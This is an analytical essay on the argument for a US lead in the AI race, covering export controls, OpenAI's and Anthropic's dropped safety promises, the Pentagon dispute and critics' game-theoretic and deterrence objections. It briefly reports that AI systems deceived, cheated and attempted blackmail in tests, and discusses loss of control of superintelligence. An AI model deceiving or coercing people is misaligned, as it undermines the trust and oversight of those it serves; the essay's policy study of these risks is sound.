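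The timing is also a problem. While the coalition is gaining its advantage, China faces the chip restrictions but receives none of the benefits, which gives it a strong reason to race. In the 2013 model's terms, a believable offer of those benefits would lower China's enmity, but military superiority aimed at China might raise it. An offer would be easier to believe if it came before either side knew who would win, but the coalition would then have less to bargain with. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejects the strategy altogether as contrary to America's security interests.

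In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei narrowed the argument to chips. He thought building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. The case looks simpler than it is because he did not discuss misalignment. If the AI itself is never dangerous, a longer lead is always better for the leader, and there is no reason to slow down and give up part of it.

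Soon afterwards, ChinaTalk asked him how someone who had warned about racing could favour export controls. He replied that the two views were compatible. If the two countries were nearly level, neither could risk slowing down, and he agreed with opponents of American safety laws that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. A wide American lead would remove this objection. He thought it was better to gain that lead by holding China back than by speeding up, since speeding up leaves less time to be careful.

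Amodei's January 2026 essay addressed both the danger of misaligned AI and the danger of authoritarian countries taking the lead. He did not think that training would inevitably make AI systems seek power. But companies had already seen their systems deceive, cheat and attempt blackmail in tests, and he regarded misalignment as "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He accepted that taking time to build AI carefully was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. Still, he considered it untenable to stop or even slow down substantially. He thought it was possible, at most, to slow down slightly if chip controls held authoritarian countries back for a few years.

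Four months later, Anthropic described a hopeful scenario for 2028 in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. A country that used its lead to slow down would see the lead shrink. Anthropic mainly wants the lead to give democracies time to set rules for AI and to reduce the pressure on companies to release products before testing them properly. That could make companies somewhat more careful without any slowdown, but it is a more modest use of a lead than Amodei described in January.

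*Policy on the AI Exponential* moved back towards safety. Amodei proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block a model's release. He also clarified the coalition's terms. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join, but every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. The present Chinese government may find this condition harder to accept than the 2024 demand that it stop competing.

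### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner thought that a healthy lead would be decisive for safety, because a country that was well ahead could give up some of that lead if it needed more time. Amodei gave the example that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making sure that its own AI was safe and still be a year and a half ahead.

A lead of two years was much longer than the real one. Suppose instead that the United States is six months ahead, and China progresses as fast as the United States did over the same ground. If American developers stop improving their models and do only safety work, China catches up after six months. To stay one month ahead, the American developers would have to resume improving their models after five. If they used a quarter of their lead, as in Amodei's example, they would have about six weeks for safety work.

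They could also slow down instead of stopping. At half speed, they would lose half a month of their six-month lead every month, so it would last a year. But in that year they would make progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so the extra time for safety would still be six months.

Copying shortens the lead. If the leader is six months ahead and stops, a rival that progresses as fast as the leader did would catch up in six months. A rival that copies the leader's methods might progress 1.5 times as fast, and would catch up in four. Theft, as in *AI 2027*, would be faster still.

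In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *Situational Awareness A Two Year Scorecard* concludes that capable AI spread in any case. DeepSeek made real technical advances of its own, and open-weight models cut the gap to months. The review adds that if Chinese companies also relied on distillation, as some American companies allege, this would support Aschenbrenner's view that a lead is worth little without protection.

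Export controls could turn the six-month lead into a year in two ways. The first is to lengthen the lead before anyone uses it for a pause. If the controls cut China's speed to three-quarters of America's, China would fall another quarter of a month behind every month, and adding six months to the lead would take two years. At half America's speed, it would take one year. The United States would have to keep going at full speed during this time, so the plan requires more racing first to allow a longer pause later.

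The other way to make the lead last longer is to slow China during the pause. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, China would have to move at half its normal speed throughout. If copying would otherwise let it move at 1.5 times normal speed, the controls would have to cut its speed by two-thirds.

Controls seem better suited to the first way, because they limit new purchases and leave China with the chips it already has. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But more computing power does not translate directly into faster progress. In May 2026 Anthropic cited uncertain estimates that American models were at least several months ahead, and wrote that Chinese companies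 had stayed close despite America's large advantage in chips. It attributes this to smuggling, Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. If that is right, the controls would add little without better enforcement and protection of American models.

Someone also has to make American companies use the time. Amodei wanted a common legal framework to manage the race among companies in democracies. The testing law he proposed later in 2026 would do part of this, but it would only let the government block a model's release. A company could keep training its next model while it waited for the results, in which case the law would delay its products without slowing its research.

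### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on the premise that a country with a lead can use the extra time for safety work, and in particular that it would use enough of it. If the time is too short, or nobody uses it, the United States may win the race and build AI that it can't control, and it would then matter little that the winner was a democracy.

People who think misalignment is unlikely do not need this premise. Their argument depends mainly on the comparison between democratic and authoritarian governments. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei both consider misalignment a serious danger, so for them an American lead is useful only if it results in AI that people control.

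Aschenbrenner and Amodei gave little evidence that a lead would leave enough time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought that aligning superhuman AI was difficult but probably achievable. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner's plan for a government takeover assumes that AI remains controllable, and finds that later research on deceptive AI has weakened the case for his optimism. Amodei's figure of six months was an illustration, not based on any estimate of how long the safety work would take. He told ChinaTalk that the approach "may be futile".

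The other premises also make this one less likely to hold. The more firmly a government believes that a lead in AI brings lasting power, and that China would use that power terribly, the less willing it will be to give up even a month of its lead. A president who accepted every other part of the argument would have strong reasons to refuse safety researchers who asked for more time.

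## How company strategy became tied to the race

AI companies are tempted to race much as presidents are, and two of the leading ones once promised in writing to resist. In 2018 OpenAI said it would stop competing if a careful rival was about to build AGI first. In 2023 Anthropic said it would stop making its models more capable whenever its safety measures fell behind. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had published new principles that left out its promise, and Anthropic had replaced its promise with a weaker one because of what its competitors might do.

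### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

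In the 2013 race model, a leader with a close rival can't take many precautions without risking its lead. If the rival gives up and helps, the leader only has to beat the next team, which may be much further behind. A promise like OpenAI's could therefore make the winner more careful.

But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival met the conditions, and a company that wants to keep competing can always doubt a rival's values or its chances of success. In the same charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It therefore had a reason to stay in the race until the conditions were met.

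OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new statement without the promise, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). In it he expects only that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for anyone. That may go too far, because OpenAI kept the charter on its website with the clause still in it. But the new principles give OpenAI a reason not to use the clause, because Altman wants to keep superintelligence out of the hands of "a small handful of companies", and helping the leading project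 to win would leave it with even fewer. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, OpenAI had already dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

Anthropic is the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans within a year or two. If OpenAI had accepted that forecast and trusted Anthropic's values, it would have had to consider assisting its main competitor. Instead, the two companies kept competing, and both prepared to go public.

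### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Transformer recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. They then concluded that they had to build similar models themselves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, the most capable of their time, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. It adds that some safety methods work only on large models, that researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to have one to prove it.

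Frontier models are expensive, so Anthropic also needs revenue. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have, Anthropic says that commercial success pays for frontier research and gives it more influence over policy and "industry norms". Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling the strategy "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others.

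The research part of Anthropic's argument shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models. They could get that access without building the models, for example through a government institute or an agreement with another company. Depending on someone else's permission would be a real disadvantage, but they would not add another competitor to the race.

The part about influence has better evidence. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy that tied its safety measures to its models' capabilities. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research group GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, and that these policies had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company far behind the frontier would probably have had fewer imitators.

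Anthropic saw the main danger of its strategy early. In 2023 it wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research, releasing Claude only after the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. By 2026 it was ahead of its competitors. A company that only wanted to study frontier models could stay a little behind, but one that needs revenue is pushed to the front because customers pay more for the best model.

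This reasoning extends easily from companies to countries. The argument in both cases is that someone worse will build the technology if the careful party stops, so the careful party should lead and use its position to set the rules. Anthropic combined the two arguments in its May 2026 paper on China, saying that a close race with China would push companies to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

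The argument for racing against other companies also depends on the argument for racing against other countries. Suppose Anthropic says it can't slow down because OpenAI would overtake it. Congress could slow both companies. To explain why it shouldn't, Anthropic has to point to a competitor that Congress can't regulate, and the only serious one is in China.

Any developer can make the company version of the argument about itself. OpenAI made much of the same argument in 2018, and Anthropic's founders then applied it against OpenAI. This is a problem because each group that decides it must be at the frontier because the others are careless adds another team to the race, and in the 2013 model more teams usually make the race more dangerous. Anthropic has made the world safer so far only if the standards it spread have done more good than the extra competition has done harm, and nobody can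 observe what the industry would look like without Anthropic.

### The pause that Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) made its promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security that made criminals unlikely to steal it and made stealing it expensive for governments.

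Anthropic said that if its models were about to become too capable for its safety measures, it would "pause the scaling" until the measures caught up. It added in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

But Williams and Freund point out that even the first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it could lower its protections if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

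The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. Anthropic cited a "collective action problem", arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If one paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

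Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections whatever its rivals did. It turned the more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to say publicly if it thought those risks were high.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that the danger is under control or until it no longer has a significant lead. This commits Anthropic in writing to use a lead for safety, which no government has done. If every competitor at this level can already show that its own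 models are safe, Anthropic must be at least as careful as they are.

These conditions do not cover the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and not especially careful. The leading American companies keep overtaking one another, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is near. The policy resembles the behaviour of the leader in the 2013 model, which takes precautions only as far as its lead allows.

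The second condition would also do little to start a slowdown. If three companies adopted it when all were already careful, each would have to stay careful. But if none of them were careful, each could wait for the other two to become careful first.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2022 essay about a race through a minefield, had pushed for the revision for about a year and led it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives reasons besides competition. The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its next generation of models against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic had turned on its level 3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after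 a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

This argument is better than the one about competitors, because it would hold even if Anthropic were well ahead. It is also worrying, because if companies can't tell that their models are dangerous until long after they may have become so, a rule that requires proof of danger may take effect too late. Karnofsky accepts that a company might one day do best to pause alone and sound the alarm, but he doesn't want to commit to it in advance.

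Anthropic's critics focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky had anticipated this criticism, arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy but conceding that it was responsible for letting people think otherwise.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because a pause would have been a believable signal of danger. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and carries on anyway would not cause the same alarm. They came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it probably wouldn't keep. They also found that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the admission would have triggered expensive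 protections or a pause. Both points seem right. But if the problem is one of collective action, the remedy is a rule that binds everyone, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get one than it should have, given its own reasoning.

In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, but it has dropped its 2023 promise to pause.

### China as a lobbying argument

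Other companies had been using competition with China to ask for things since before OpenAI wrote its charter. These examples come from Transformer's history of the argument:

| Date | Who and where | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman, to US intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, in Senate testimony | With too many restrictions, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" | Freedom to develop technology such as facial recognition |
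| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | The defeat of SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful models |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the Trump administration's AI plan | American AI must prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
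| August 2025 | A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies would "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | The election of candidates who favour the industry |

A year before OpenAI promised to step aside for a careful rival, its leader reportedly asked for public money to win a race against a Chinese project. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In its 2025 comments, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal.

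Anthropic and Nvidia both argued from the premise that America should beat China, but they asked for opposite policies, each suited to the company's own business. Anthropic argued that America would stay ahead by keeping chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Transformer's history is part of an argument that the story of a race is largely false. It draws on a paper by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, who chose striking examples to support that view. Many of the people quoted, including Zuckerberg and the partners of Andreessen Horowitz, were never AI safety thinkers. Still, the quotations are evidence that when the argument for a democratic lead reached Washington, companies there were already using China as a reason to oppose regulation. Safety thinkers who wanted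 a lead so they could slow down later were using much the same words as lobbyists who never wanted to slow down.

### How far self-interest explains it

Desmarais reports that Anthropic reached a valuation of $800 billion in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration for a public share offering, which according to Axios might value the company at more than $1 trillion. OpenAI was also preparing an offering and wanted to list first, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Investors who buy shares at such prices expect fast growth, so a long pause would cost far more in 2026 than it would have in 2023, when Anthropic promised one.

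Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, also accuses Anthropic of having weakened bills and of proposing laws too mild for the dangers Amodei describes. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, yet he wanted to begin with laws that only required companies to be open about their safety practices. California did not pass such a law until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Amodei's later proposal for mandatory testing answers part of this criticism.

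Hashim's more damaging example is that Amodei has warned that undemocratic countries with large data centres might use AI to seize power, but has let such countries invest in Anthropic. Someone who cared only about keeping AI out of authoritarian hands would presumably have turned this money down. Anthropic could answer that it needs the money to stay at the frontier. The company was founded on the same argument, which could be used to excuse almost any source of funds.

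Other evidence points the other way. Anthropic loses customers by refusing to sell its models to companies under Chinese control, although the refusal also makes those models harder to copy. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also proposes legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. Large companies sometimes support rules because small competitors can't afford to comply, but these thresholds would exempt small competitors and cover Anthropic.

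Most of Anthropic's positions don't show whether it is acting on principle or for profit, because either motive could explain them. Dropping the pause kept the company at the frontier, which it believes is good for safety and which is certainly good for revenue. Chip controls hold back both the Chinese government and Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked the US government to promote exports of American AI, which Anthropic sells. Cases where acting on a principle hurts the company are more informative, and the largest of these in early 2026 was its dispute with the US government.

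### The dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract. Anthropic did not want the military to use its models to aim autonomous weapons or carry out surveillance inside the United States. Transformer reports that the Pentagon wanted these restrictions removed before it would agree to the contract.

Anthropic refused in February. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Desmarais. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and switched to Claude.

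The refusal is good evidence that money doesn't explain everything Anthropic does. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and the new customers made up for some of the loss, but the company risked losing all its federal business and antagonizing an administration whose help it wanted on chip controls.

The dispute is more troubling for the argument that democracies should lead. Amodei had written in an essay the same month that no democracy should use AI for domestic mass surveillance. He wanted the United States to lead, but its government then insisted on a contract without a limit on domestic surveillance. Officials may simply have thought that such decisions were theirs to make, so this doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. They also had a democratic case, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The company itself wrote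 in May that responsibility for AI's rules "should rest with democratically elected governments". But Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of a democratic lead, was evidently unwilling to trust the US government with Claude unless it accepted conditions.

His conditions also had little effect on what the government could obtain, because the Pentagon could still get a leading company's models from OpenAI, whatever terms OpenAI secured. Anthropic had cited this problem in general terms as its reason for dropping the pause, arguing that a careful company that holds back alone may only give up its place to someone else. OpenAI's deal came four days after Anthropic's new policy took effect.

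Yet in this case Anthropic held back. One explanation is that it was willing to act alone as long as it could stay in the race. A company that refuses a contract loses a customer but can keep training its models, whereas a company that pauses may lose its place at the frontier, on which its whole strategy depends.

The assumption that democracies will use AI acceptably can't depend on their companies' scruples, because a government can choose a different supplier. It requires laws that bind the government whichever company it buys from. Later in 2026, Amodei proposed laws on autonomous weapons and the bulk purchase of personal data, which partly overlap with the restrictions the Pentagon had refused to accept. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass them over the administration's objections.

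## Objections from within the field

Many AI safety thinkers never accepted the argument for a democratic lead, which holds that the United States should stay ahead to make AI safe. Between 2022 and mid-2026 they criticised nearly every premise of it. Some believe that nobody can learn to control superintelligence in time. If they are right, the argument fails, because it wouldn't matter who was ahead. Other critics think that seeking a lead makes China more dangerous, that China isn't trying to build superintelligence, or that slowing down would be easier and require fewer sacrifices than people assume. These other objections mostly limit the argument without defeating it, since the United States would still have to decide what to do if China carried on.

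### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's entente strategy in October 2024 with *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He put AGI in the second category because developers were closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He argued that companies had mostly trained their models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. When a reader offered one, he objected that it put no numerical limit on the risk.

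In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. They want a treaty that bans the development of superintelligence and puts advanced chips under international monitoring. The limit on how many chips someone could own without monitoring could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

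The 2013 race model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts a slower pace. Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anybody can do this yet. If even the most careful leader could reach a safety level of only 0.05, the chance of disaster would be 95% no matter how long its lead was.

How likely disaster must be before racing stops making sense depends on what the rival does. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compared three simple games for two players who each own ten units and choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. In the suicide race, any building destroys what both players own. The mixed game has a 50% chance of destruction if anybody builds, and otherwise follows the rules of the arms race. These are one player's expected payoffs:

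| Game | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Mixed game | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

A player should always build in the arms race and never in the suicide race. In the mixed game the best choice is to copy the rival, since building is better than not building if the rival builds (−6 against −10), but worse if the rival doesn't (−1 against 0).

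With these payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is higher. Grace made up the payoffs, and the results depend heavily on the one for destruction, which is a loss of ten units, the same as for losing to the rival. If destruction meant a loss of 90 units instead, building alone would not be worth the risk once the chance of destruction passed 9%. AI researchers in Grace's surveys typically put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%.

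The 90% threshold stays the same however bad destruction is, because if the rival is already building, both players face the danger anyway and each might as well compete for the prize. This assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is optimistic because competition leaves everyone less time for precautions. Still, misalignment is a much stronger reason to want everyone to stop than to stop when a rival won't.

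In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing but describe a case in which it is rational. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, so building it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which the United States would regard as equally catastrophic whether or not China kept control. A government that cares only about national survival would accept the 10% risk.

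That conclusion depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Suppose that dominance is a third as bad and that China also has a 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm from holding back is then 20% × (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓), or 8% of the harm of extinction, while the expected harm from building is still 10%. So people who agree about the risk of misalignment can disagree about racing if they differ over how bad a Chinese victory would be.

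In one case in Grace's more detailed model, a player should spend everything on safety even though the conditions seem to favor racing even more. Misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who spends everything on safety has no chance of coming first. But the player's safety work is half as useful to the rival as it is to the player, and in the model, making the rival's victory safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. A company that accepted this reasoning would share its safety research with Chinese competitors.

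Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the hurry among AI companies is not evidence that hurrying is in their interest, though many people take it as proof. Grace compares the companies to cities that each rush to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can. A horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' haste is no evidence of which it contains.

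Tegmark proposed instead to press ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, and to withhold approval from AGI until its makers could quantify the risk. Regulators already require this for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thought the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they had for medicines and aircraft, and would then press other countries to follow.

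A government could hold companies to strict standards while its armed forces worked on AGI in secret. The plan also leaves the hardest problem unsolved, which is how a regulator who permits only controllable AI can tell whether a system is controllable.

For people who are nearly certain that control will fail, Tegmark's objection defeats the argument for a democratic lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think control is achievable, so for them the objection is a reason to prefer a joint halt if they can get one.

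### How seeking a lead can provoke a rival

A security dilemma arises when a state can't make itself safer without making its rivals feel less safe. Missile defences are an example. A country that can shoot down incoming missiles is better protected, but its rival may fear that it plans to strike first and then block the retaliation. If the rival builds more missiles in response, both countries end up poorer and no safer, even if neither meant to attack. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

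Katzke and Futerman apply the idea to superintelligence. They grant two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would find support for this fear in Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he hopes for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

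A rival in this position might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project could succeed. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its project. This would be very hard, because the project would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
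- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be so close that neither country had time to spare for safety.

Good security wouldn't solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if its spies can't steal the research. If they can, China keeps up and the American lead disappears. Knowledge also spreads without spying. An essay in Lawfare argues that competitors copy and reverse-engineer AI advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up their progress.

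Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a country could both gain a decisive advantage and keep control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, they argue, rivals would have time to match the leader or interfere. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave safety researchers the least time to adapt. They seem right about sudden jumps, but they may underestimate the chance of gaining that advantage gradually, since chip controls could stop other countries from keeping up.

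In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its rival's enmity (D/e), so doubling the lead does not increase safety if it also doubles the enmity. The model also leaves out the possibility that a rival might attack. In the model, a team that has fallen behind can only cut its precautions, so a leader with a long enough lead can take every precaution and still win. But a real state that can no longer win the race can also attack the leader, and a long lead may give it the strongest reason to do so.

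In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a plan on this threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt, who had chaired the commission that recommended chip controls in 2021, and Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, were less likely critics of racing. In January 2025, according to Transformer, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, he, Hendrycks and Schmidt warned against seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

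They expect what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals could start by spying, then get insiders or hackers to quietly sabotage the training. If that failed, they could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, or even bomb data centres. Burying a data centre would offer some protection from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

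Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and that governments should keep it stable. They recommend placing data centres far from cities, letting rivals see what happens inside them, and making clear in advance which actions would bring which response. They still want the United States to compete in chips, drones and economic strength, and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

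Hendrycks and colleagues also take misalignment seriously, and think people would probably lose control if AI systems took over AI research at full speed. They contrast the risks that officials might accept in a race with those that scientists accepted in the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate only a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

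Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, think a policy of sabotage could slow AI for a while but probably couldn't stop it permanently. They also worry that if countries learned to protect their projects from hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Outsiders also can't easily tell when an ordinary training run has become a bid for dominance, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues count the choice of thresholds among the problems that have no tidy solution.

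Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so agreements tend to collapse. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table seems to list these last two payoffs in the wrong order, which would make holding back the best choice every time.)

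With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so the agreement could survive even if inspectors missed a lot. But if racing alone were worth 9 and a mutual race 5, each country would have to be at least 83% sure that the other would hold back. Imperfect inspections are therefore enough only if both governments already believe that racing would be terrible.

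Opponents of racing also disagree about enforcement. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman reply that once political leaders understand the danger, the fear of conflict may be enough to make countries comply.

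Inspectors would also have to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman expected this to be fairly easy, because such a project would need the largest data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the wider economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence make their money by selling each new model to businesses and the public.

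Winning the race could also be dangerous at home. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over other Americans, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. A race makes the problem worse because it encourages speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. This argument challenges the premise that democracies would use powerful AI acceptably, and it is harder to answer the more powerful one expects AI to be. Amodei's proposed limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance would help only if the people in control of the AI obeyed them.

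The best reply to the security dilemma is that China had its own ambitions before anyone proposed an entente strategy. The Chinese government set its 2030 goal in 2017. If the United States gave up its lead to reassure China and China pressed on, the lead might be hard to regain.

This reply is a good defense of a moderate version of the argument. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The reply is a much weaker defense of Aschenbrenner's version, in which a government project secures victory before offering China a deal. If superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, China has good reason not to wait for the offer.

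### Whether China is racing

In November 2024, the top recommendation of a commission that advises Congress on China was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind this recommendation very thin. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race largely a fiction. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he argues that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win" and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West.

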